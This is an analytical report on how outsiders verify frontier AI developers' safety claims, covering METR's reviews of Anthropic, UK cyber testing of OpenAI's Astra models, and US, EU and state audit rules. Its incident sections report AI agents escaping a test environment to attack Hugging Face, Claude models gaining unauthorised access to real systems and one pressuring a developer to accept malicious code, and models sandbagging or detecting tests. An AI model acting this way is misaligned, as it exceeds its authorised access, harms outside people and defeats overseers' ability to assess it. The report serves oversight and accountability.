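An auditor can check what a company did as well as its written procedures. The FDA found that records of a company's actions were more revealing than its manuals. An auditor can trace a complaint from last year through to the change in the software, or ask an engineer who raised a concern what happened next. Under the UN rules, the assessor can also compare the safety case with test results and reports from the road. If a company's documents estimate that a certain failure happens once in a million hours, but its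 cars have had three such failures this month in far fewer hours of driving, the documents probably understate the risk.

That check works only if companies write the documents frankly, and American carmakers have a reason to be guarded. They told NHTSA that safety cases, audit records and incident reports would give opposing lawyers an enormous amount of material, and asked that internal safety analyses not be used as admissions in court. The request is self-serving, but the danger is real, because engineers may not write down concerns that they expect a jury to hear. Congress could protect candid analysis while keeping test results and crash data available to the courts.

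The idea behind the FDA pilot has reappeared at the UN. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed an "AI management system" for vehicles, which would regulate how a manufacturer handles data, training and changes to its models. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one purpose is to avoid reapproving each updated model, which is attractive when a company updates its software every month. But a few weeks earlier, Japan had warned that systems in which one AI model does all the driving are hard to interpret, and that investigators may struggle to find out why one of them crashed. For such a system, a new version's behaviour is hard to infer from the quality of the process that produced it. Waymo's own approval process did not stop it from releasing a school-bus fix that failed.

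## Frontier AI: what outside reviewers found when they checked developers' safety claims

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, make safety claims about harms that have mostly never happened, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Nobody can check these claims against an accident rate, as a regulator can with car crashes, so outsiders have to examine the developer's evidence or test the model themselves.

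### What developers say, and who decides

Developers say they welcome outside scrutiny, within limits. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessments complement a company's own safety work but do not replace it. It reasons that internal teams have "deep knowledge of their systems", while outsiders bring independent methods and specialist skills. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside testing as extra protection against "self-confirmation", the risk that the company's own staff find what they hoped to find.

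Hardly anyone disagrees with the forum that developers should keep their internal safety teams. The competence argument concerns who makes the decisions. Developers usually choose the assessor, the timing and the depth of the assessment, and then decide themselves whether to release the model.

OpenAI has published extracts from its contracts with assessors, who must sign non-disclosure agreements. Assessors may publish research based on their work only after OpenAI approves it in writing, and the contract treats their results as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offers to pay every assessor, though some decline, and payment never depends on the result.

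These terms would let OpenAI block an unwelcome finding. Several groups have published reports after going through the review, but a reader cannot tell what an assessor had to leave out. This is third-party assessment but not external verification, because the developer can overrule the assessor on what the public learns.

Developers can still give reviewers good access. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside groups early versions of the model. Some tested it with its safeguards removed, and some could read its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. That text can reveal that a model is deliberately underperforming on a test.

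OpenAI's best case for relying on insiders comes from gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. Testing how dangerous a malicious user could make it took large experiments that few organisations outside the big laboratories can run, so OpenAI ran them itself and asked outsiders to criticise its methods and results. It changed the experiments in response, then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Reviewers can spot a bad assumption without rerunning the experiments, but the forum acknowledges that a review of methods cannot catch mistakes that appear only when someone runs the test.

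### METR agrees with Anthropic, for its own reasons

The best-documented checks on a developer's safety claims come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It has reviewed Anthropic's assessments of its own models several times since October 2025. In the first review, METR (2025) saw unredacted drafts and obtained further non-public evidence in writing and in conversation, and both organisations revised their documents several times during the review. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak.

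METR was more critical in May. Anthropic had argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, and relied partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report since the model's release that it had automated research in a key field.

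Anthropic was therefore right about the risk, but its evidence was inadequate. An outsider who checked only the conclusion would have found no problem. The miscounted answer is a small mistake, but a second reader easily catches mistakes of this kind, which an author tends to miss.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the models it had built between February and July. A security blogger who read all 186 pages noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that the company had raised its rating for the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". This is the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend where it could do serious damage. Anthropic's case consisted of eight claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its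 safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment.

METR's reviewers agreed in October that the risk was probably low. But Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes gave limited AI capabilities as the main reason, and put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

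METR's agreement is much less reassuring than it sounds, because its main reason for agreeing is likely to weaken with each release. Anthropic's business is selling more capable models. For a model to cause a catastrophe, it has to be capable of causing one, be inclined to, and get past whatever would stop it. Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer puts the chance that a model is capable at 2%, and has no confidence in any estimate of the other two conditions. The reviewer can then say only that the risk is at most 2%. If the next model has a 40% chance of being capable, that upper limit rises to 40%, even if Anthropic's training and monitoring are exactly as good as before.

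Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments and changed no conclusions. Publishing this criticism counts in favour of Anthropic's candour. But the reviewers had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

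### How fast is "not yet by a factor of 2"?

The gap between public and private evidence mattered more in November, when METR published two documents about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

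*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public report in August acknowledged that AI had sped up its work a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

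The public statement was true as a best guess, but it left out the uncertainty. A reader would reasonably have thought that Anthropic was comfortably below two, when a rise of about 1.5% would have brought that indicator to two. The statement was still far less misleading than Cruise telling reporters that its car had stopped at once.

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had far more access than for the October review, including extensive private data. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and disclose that redactions had affected the evidence behind them. Anthropic's reason is fair, since details of how to speed up AI research would help its rivals do the same, but the redactions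 left readers with little evidence they could use to dispute METR's judgement.

### A dangerous rating confirmed

OpenAI's claim about its Astra models held up well. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that the company said on 7 August 2026 it had paused parts of Astra's development because internal tests showed large advances in coding and cybersecurity. The tests put the model past OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber risk, the highest level in its framework.

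The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested the Astra models' hacking ability independently of OpenAI's evaluations and published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) on 1 December. It built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, deliberately left no route in, and had security specialists review the design. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times, and an unrelated technical problem stopped its twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The institute considered that the results supported the Critical rating for both Astra models.

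A model that succeeded 78% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve attempts, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is probably higher than that. A few successes can prove that a model has an ability, but proving that a system will almost never do something takes an enormous amount of testing, such as the 300 million miles of driving needed to show that a car seldom kills people. Outsiders can therefore check a developer's claim that its model is dangerous with far less testing than a claim that it is safe.

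A setup error in the institute's test gave the models extra access at the start, and the network had no security team watching for intruders, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, but a real company with alert defenders might do better than these figures suggest. The institute had also misjudged how quickly models would improve. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reported that the institute had expected the test to last "for a lot longer". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

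The institute also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which is the right way to measure what a model can do. The Zero Energy results therefore do not test the claim that those safeguards work. That claim is the important one for most people, because they use the version with safeguards on.

### A dispute over OpenAI's own rules

OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings had caused an argument earlier in the year. In February, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was the first model the company treated as "High" risk in cybersecurity, one level below "Critical". OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level but could not rule it out.

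The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not followed its own safety framework. The group read the framework as requiring safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself when a model is rated High in cybersecurity, and said OpenAI had launched without them. If the group is right, OpenAI might also have broken a California law that requires developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

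OpenAI denied this, Fortune reported. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only when strong cyber ability was combined with long-range autonomy, the capacity to pursue a goal over a long period without human help. The company's tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI's position is a little awkward because its system card advertises the model's ability to "take on long-running tasks". Doing a long programming job is not necessarily long-range autonomy, but the two are similar enough that an outsider might want to see the tests. OpenAI was also less cautious about autonomy than about hacking. It assumed the model had High cyber ability because it could not rule that out, but it accepted indirect tests as sufficient evidence that the model lacked autonomy.

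In OpenAI's favour, it volunteered the High rating as a precaution. If every precautionary rating brings legal duties, companies will have a reason to stop giving them.

OpenAI's engineering skill does not settle what the rule means, just as Tesla's did not in the brake pedal case. But Tesla had to interpret a rule that someone else had written, while OpenAI wrote the framework, judged whether the model met its conditions, and explained afterwards what the ambiguous part meant. A company that does all three can almost always find that it complied, even if everyone involved is honest.

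The Midas Project complained again in September, after OpenAI released its first Astra models. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for "loss of control", and that the group said OpenAI had not done so. This complaint should be easier to settle, because anyone can check whether the assessments were published.

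### What internal testing missed in the summer of 2026

By then, several incidents had shown that developers could lose track of their models during testing itself.

| Incident | What went wrong with the test | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, July | Agents got out of OpenAI's research environment | Hugging Face, by OpenAI's account |
| Three incidents with Claude models, disclosed 30 July | A test that should have been offline had internet access | Anthropic, searching old records |
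| A fourth Claude incident, from January | The same fault | Anthropic, in August, while preparing records for METR |
| Claude Mythos 5 affects real people, reported 4 August | The UK institute had allowed internet access | The UK institute |

The most serious incident was the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes hundreds of AI agents, running on experimental OpenAI models, attacking the company for about two and a half days. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs over the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". These are one side's allegations in a lawsuit, but OpenAI itself says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

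OpenAI already knew that its models were good at hacking. By its own account, it did not anticipate that they would escape its test environment, and its monitoring did not alert it when they did. On 18 August, the company said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to that week's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026).

Anthropic's incidents were smaller, and it found them itself. It searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. An outside partner had built the tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error made this untrue. The search missed a group of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic noticed the gap only while assembling material for METR, when that incident was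 about seven months old.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's next search, which covered about 481 million transcripts. Anthropic first looked for signs of internet access, then had Claude read the 9.2 million transcripts flagged at that stage. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. No outside body could have done this without Anthropic's systems, which supports the claim that insiders are better placed to look. But the prospect of showing the records to an outsider exposed the gap in the first search. The results also call for caution because Anthropic relied on its own model to judge the behaviour of its own models.

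In the last incident, an external assessor, the AI Security Institute, was responsible for the setup, and despite its independence it was no better than the developers at containing a model. It had deliberately allowed internet access, as it normally did in cyber tests at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. In one case it pressured a real software developer to accept malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The institute published its own account and no longer allows internet access by default.

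XenoSpectrum reports that both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested and that newer models behaved better. They disagreed about whether the improvement came from better training or from the newer models' ability to detect tests. If the models could detect tests, good results would be weak evidence of how they behave in ordinary use, whoever ran the test.

Developers' internal checks did sometimes work. OpenAI's own tests prompted the August pause, and in late September it scrapped the release of a new Astra model, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within what users had authorised (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). Giving up a launch over an internal finding is what one would hope a competent and honest developer would do, but OpenAI did so two months after an accident had drawn everyone's attention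 to exactly that fault.

### What outsiders get to see

Outside testers often have little time. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had been giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, down from several months for earlier ones. A GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that testers had found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. A tester with a few days would have missed them and could honestly have reported finding nothing.

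Some developers give outsiders almost nothing to check. Only three of the seven companies graded in the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 AI Safety Index (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber attacks. METR and the UK institute have concentrated on companies that already do some of this work, so their findings probably make the whole industry look better than it is.

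The depth of reviewers' access varies even at one company. The October review of Anthropic's misalignment claims relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Jurkovic and colleagues described their work as relatively lightweight. They could criticise the company's reasoning but could not look for evidence missing from the report. The JATR panel was similarly limited when it had two weeks with Boeing's certification documents.

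METR had better access in an earlier project. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from exceptions that it flagged, METR reported no other redactions that mattered to its conclusions. In a progress report that June, METR (2026) said that broad analysis and deep access had let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its previous projects had needed. It also argued for assessing each company regularly, because models can do harm inside a company before anyone outside can use them. The attack on Hugging Face a month later involved experimental models.

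Anthropic has since gone further than its competitors. In September 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. From 15 October, six METR staff had company computers, desks and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team, according to Akinai's Japanese-language news report *Anthropic gives six METR staff employee-level access* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis.

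Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for financial auditors.

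The point about authority seems the strongest. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, but Anthropic could end this arrangement at any time, and METR knows that. Six people is also a small staff, given that the FAA had 45 overseeing Boeing and still did not understand MCAS. The social ties are harder to judge. METR's published reviews were not written to please a friend, and in a field this small, almost anyone qualified to examine a frontier developer will know people who work at one. Gyges goes too far in suggesting that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight, since it produced the finding about the early warning threshold within weeks.

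Another objection is that outsiders may have little to verify yet. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies do not make structured, standardised claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, and a company may have trained its model to do well on the available tests without making it safer. Cotra therefore wants companies to make their evidence about risk public, because safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. Because of the redactions in METR's November assessment, for example, a regulator writing a rule about AI speeding up AI research could learn METR's conclusion but could not see most of the evidence for it.

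### Four levels of assurance

Outside reviews differ so much in depth that readers need to know which kind they are looking at. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one AI system. At higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine more of the company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions.

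AAL-1 roughly matches the best auditing practice when the proposal appeared, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for any developer within about a year of the state of the art. AAL-2, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, requires more private information, less reliance on the company's statements and a fuller look at risks across the organisation. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company was deceiving them about anything important.

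METR's October review was based on a document that Anthropic wrote, so it would sit near the bottom of this scale. Its November assessment looks closer to AAL-2. A company determined to hide something could still do so at that level, and the Cruise case suggests how much it could hide. Officials who depended on Cruise's briefings had roughly the kind of information a low-level audit uses, and several of them did not learn about the dragging.

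The proposal also addresses some weaknesses in current practice. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor. People moving between auditors and developers would have to wait before starting the new job. A separate body would audit the auditors. Each audit would list its assumptions and lapse when one stopped being true. This last rule is badly needed, because METR's November review covered models from mid-July, nearly four months earlier.

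Several people who worked on the proposal belong to organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from more demand for audits. This is a reason to look at the alternatives, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

### Auditors on the payroll

One alternative is to strengthen checks inside the company. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI argued that developers should have internal auditors, which are standard in large companies. These employees examine whether the company's risk management works, but they are independent of senior management and report directly to the board of directors. Schuett thought they could find practices that were not working, give the board a more accurate idea of the risks, and act as a contact for whistleblowers.

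An internal auditor who reports to the board has advantages over outside reviewers. The auditor works at the company all year, can see trade secrets without arguments over redactions, and can search hundreds of millions of transcripts on the company's own machines. At OpenAI, an internal auditor might have asked before July who was responsible for noticing if a test agent reached the internet. Reporting to the board also addresses a weakness of Boeing's arrangement, in which company managers supervised the employees who acted for the FAA.

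Schuett acknowledged that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on whether individual auditors can recognise a bad practice. It also cannot supply external verification, because the auditors work for the developer and the board decides what to do with their findings, so it can withhold an embarrassing report from the public.

Schuett presented internal audit as an obvious first step that might not be enough, and companies with both internal and external auditors normally coordinate their work. The two conflict only if a developer offers internal audit as a substitute for outside auditing. Such a developer would be better organised, but it would still be making the competence argument, because outsiders would have to take the quality of its auditors on trust.

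## Whether AI rules require outside checks

METR can examine Anthropic only for as long as Anthropic allows it. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois have all drafted bills that would make such checks compulsory, but California and New York removed the audit clauses before their bills became law. The requirements that remain elsewhere give developers considerable control over the check.

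### California drops its auditors twice

In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train. The final text of *SB 1047* would have required developers of these models to hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2026, to check their compliance with the bill's main safety section. In an earlier draft, audits would have begun in 2028, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

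Besides requiring paperwork, that section barred developers from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. An auditor would therefore almost certainly have had to consider whether the developer's view of the risk was reasonable. Auditors would have seen unredacted documents and followed rules set by a state agency. Developers had to publish the audit report but could redact trade secrets and anything dangerous, and the Attorney General could demand the full version. Auditors who recklessly broke the rules risked fines of up to $10 million for a set of related violations. But developers would have picked their own auditors, who could not have stopped a release.

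Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, including its audit requirement. He objected to which models it covered, arguing that regulating only the largest ones could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, a narrower bill about transparency. That July, an Assembly committee added annual audits to the bill despite objections from technology companies, as Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* linked the audits to the "trust but verify" approach of a working group Newsom had set up after his veto.

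These auditors would have had a smaller job, checking only whether a developer was following its own safety protocol. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said of the developers that "they will be defining their own safety protocols". Limiting audits to this check means accepting much of the competence argument, because the company still sets the standard, and a developer with a weak protocol could get a perfect score.

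Such an audit would still have been useful, because the auditor also had to check that the protocol was clear enough for someone to tell whether the developer was following it. OpenAI defended its release of GPT-5.3-Codex partly by calling its own framework ambiguous, and an auditor with this duty should have found the ambiguity before the model came out.

The audits were not due to start until 2030. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 53* (2025), says the delay would give "the nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. By September legislators had removed the audit requirement. The committee's September analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists the removal first among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright, while the California Chamber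 of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless it was amended. Anthropic supported it.

Two less prominent cuts also weakened outside checks. The July bill would have required developers to disclose how long outside assessors had with a model before release, whether they were independent, and what limits the developer had placed on their work or on what they could reveal. The September version required only a summary of the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The July bill would also have barred developers from using contracts to stop outside assessors reporting certain dangers to the Attorney General, but the September version protected only employees.

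California's *SB 53*, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. A developer that uses none can apparently comply by saying so, much like a carmaker filling in NHTSA's voluntary self-assessment. The law is stricter than that scheme in that it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about whether a developer is following its framework. The state can therefore punish a false claim, but it has no auditor to help detect one.

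### New York follows, Illinois doesn't

Early versions of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act similarly required an annual independent audit. Legislators removed that requirement before they passed the bill in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act without it that December. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the California and New York laws together as an emerging national standard for transparency.

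Illinois then required audits in SB 315. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire a third party every year to check that it complies with the law's section on safety frameworks. The auditor must report any failure to comply and make recommendations. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents this as a move from transparency to verification. Since the big developers sell the same models in every state, an Illinois audit could find faults that also matter to people in California and New York.

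| Bill | Audits begin | What the auditor checks | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text | 2026 | Compliance with safety duties set by the state | The governor vetoed the bill |
| SB 53, July 2025 | 2030 | Compliance with the developer's own protocol | Legislators removed the audits |
| SB 53, as signed | Never | Nothing | It became law |
| RAISE Act, as signed | Never | Nothing | It became law |
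| Illinois SB 315 | 2028 | Compliance with the section on safety frameworks | The state kept the audits |

California has meanwhile considered how to regulate auditors. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* describes a bill that would require them to enrol with the state from 2027 before carrying out any AI audit required by state law. Another bill would define an AI auditor and have a state agency publish safety standards, according to the Assembly privacy committee's analysis. Such rules would help if California restored the audits, but SB 53 does not require audits of frontier developers.

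### Europe's rule and its exceptions

The American audit clauses mostly concern whether a company follows its own rules. The European Union also wants outsiders to test the model. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can show they meet them by following a voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test each of these models for serious risks, in addition to their own tests.

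Under the first of the code's two exceptions, a developer may rely on its own tests if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the full process. Roughly, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must know of no other reason to think it riskier. This should rarely excuse a company's best new model, since companies usually release such models because they score higher. The exception will mostly apply to smaller and cheaper models, which seems sensible.

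The other exception applies when a developer searches early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and cannot appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This is a reasonable response to the shortage of evaluators, but a reluctant developer could use it to avoid outside evaluation. It could offer too little time or access, or insist on contract terms that no independent group would accept, and then report that it found no suitable evaluators. European officials would have to read the terms of the offer to catch this.

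Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the evaluator rule. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the code went beyond the AI Act. Meta is still subject to the act and must show compliance in some other way, but it has not promised to use outside evaluators.

### Four commitments at the White House

A year later, in Washington, Meta did promise to hire an outside auditor. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control, which had no deadlines at first. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports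 that the companies and the administration agreed on some dates in December, and that the White House published them.

| Commitment | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and stop them hacking other systems | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks these controls | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
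| An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board that oversees all of this and makes sure the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The six companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Their leaders declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). Deutscher adds that the companies already had several of these measures in place. OpenAI, for example, had internal controls in July, but its agents got past them to attack Hugging Face.

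The administration seems to have two views of outside checks. The accord calls for independent auditors, but Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and told reporters, "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." Duball reports both remarks in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In 2023, Eric Schmidt used much the same premise as the second remark to argue that companies should set their own boundaries. The models are hard to examine, but METR's staff were working inside Anthropic about two weeks after Trump's remarks.

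Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as formalising the industry's self-regulation. Signatories Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it a start, whereas David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Under the text, the steps could still become law later.

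Two academics at the University of Southern California also disagreed about the accord, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Shri Narayanan thought it balanced innovation and regulation, while Robin Jia doubted that anyone should put "so much faith in self-policing" after the summer's hacking incidents.

### An auditor by New Year's Eve

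Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, pointed out that the companies have to hire an auditor by 31 December but have not agreed when the auditor must finish. If a board committee meets by 31 January to review compliance, it may do so only a month after the company has hired its auditor and on the day the minimum standards are due. The committee seems unlikely to have a proper audit by then.

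The auditor's task is also unclear. Under the September text, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls are working. In the December statement, the external auditor is there "to monitor model safety", which could mean testing the models directly. An auditor who checks only the controls could confirm that staff review every alert without finding out whether the model can disable the alerts.

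The accord also does not define who counts as an auditor or what makes one independent. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, made this criticism in Fortune (*Schellman CEO*, 2026). A firm could help a developer design its controls and then audit them, or agree to leave the biggest risks out of scope and issue a favourable report. Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent review of auditors' work. She also thinks a good audit needs both people who understand how models behave and people who know how to examine a company, and that neither group is automatically qualified to do the other's job.

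Schellman and A-LIGN both sell this kind of audit, and A-LIGN's Patrick Sullivan argued for similar rules in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). Strict rules would protect established firms from cheaper rivals, and the mention of honest auditors "being undercut" in the summary of Sullivan's article suggests as much. Depending on how officials wrote the qualifications, the rules could even exclude a nonprofit such as METR, which understands frontier models better than most audit firms do. But the gaps exist even if the firms pointing them out have a commercial interest in the rules. Wiener's 2024 bill addressed several of them by giving auditors access to unredacted material and having a state agency write the rules for auditors.

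The accord currently promises third-party assessment rather than external verification, because the company chooses the auditor, can apparently limit what the auditor sees, and does not have to publish the result. A developer that wants a serious audit can still commission one, but the accord gives outsiders no way to distinguish that developer from one that bought the quickest audit available. OceanGate's blog post about its in-house experts left outsiders with the same problem.

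### A check by the state

The federal government has a stronger check than anything in the accord. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework giving officials access to the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), which recounts these events, concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

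A private auditor under the accord writes a report and relies on the board to act on it. Commerce Department officials, by contrast, took two products off the market for 19 days. Anthropic does not employ these officials and could not overrule them, so their intervention comes closer to external verification than any of the audits, at least in its independence.

Officials may also know things that developers don't. OpenAI writes in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that the government has abilities "that no private company can replicate", including access to classified intelligence and expertise in defending against chemical and biological weapons. For example, a developer can measure whether its model answers questions about a pathogen correctly, but it may not know which steps have defeated real weapons programmes. Someone who knows this can judge whether the model's answers would have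 made a difference. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the blueprint appeared the day after the executive order, in a week when Sam Altman was meeting congressional leaders, so OpenAI was lobbying as well as analysing. Its argument is still striking because a leading developer is saying that it is not always the best judge of its own product's dangers.

The weakness of the federal check is that its rules are secret. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this. A company that cannot read the rules cannot design a model to satisfy them, and larger rivals that meet officials regularly probably know better what is expected. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information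 on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026).

Some secrecy makes sense, since a published list of the government's weapons tests could help a hostile state train a model that passes them but still has the dangerous knowledge. But officials could publish the procedure, the grounds for stopping a release and a company's right of appeal without revealing the test questions. Unless they do, outsiders can't tell whether officials stopped a release because they found a danger in the model or because they disliked the company that made it. That doubt matters more in Anthropic's case than in most, because Amodei is, in Basu's words, a "MAGA bogeyman".

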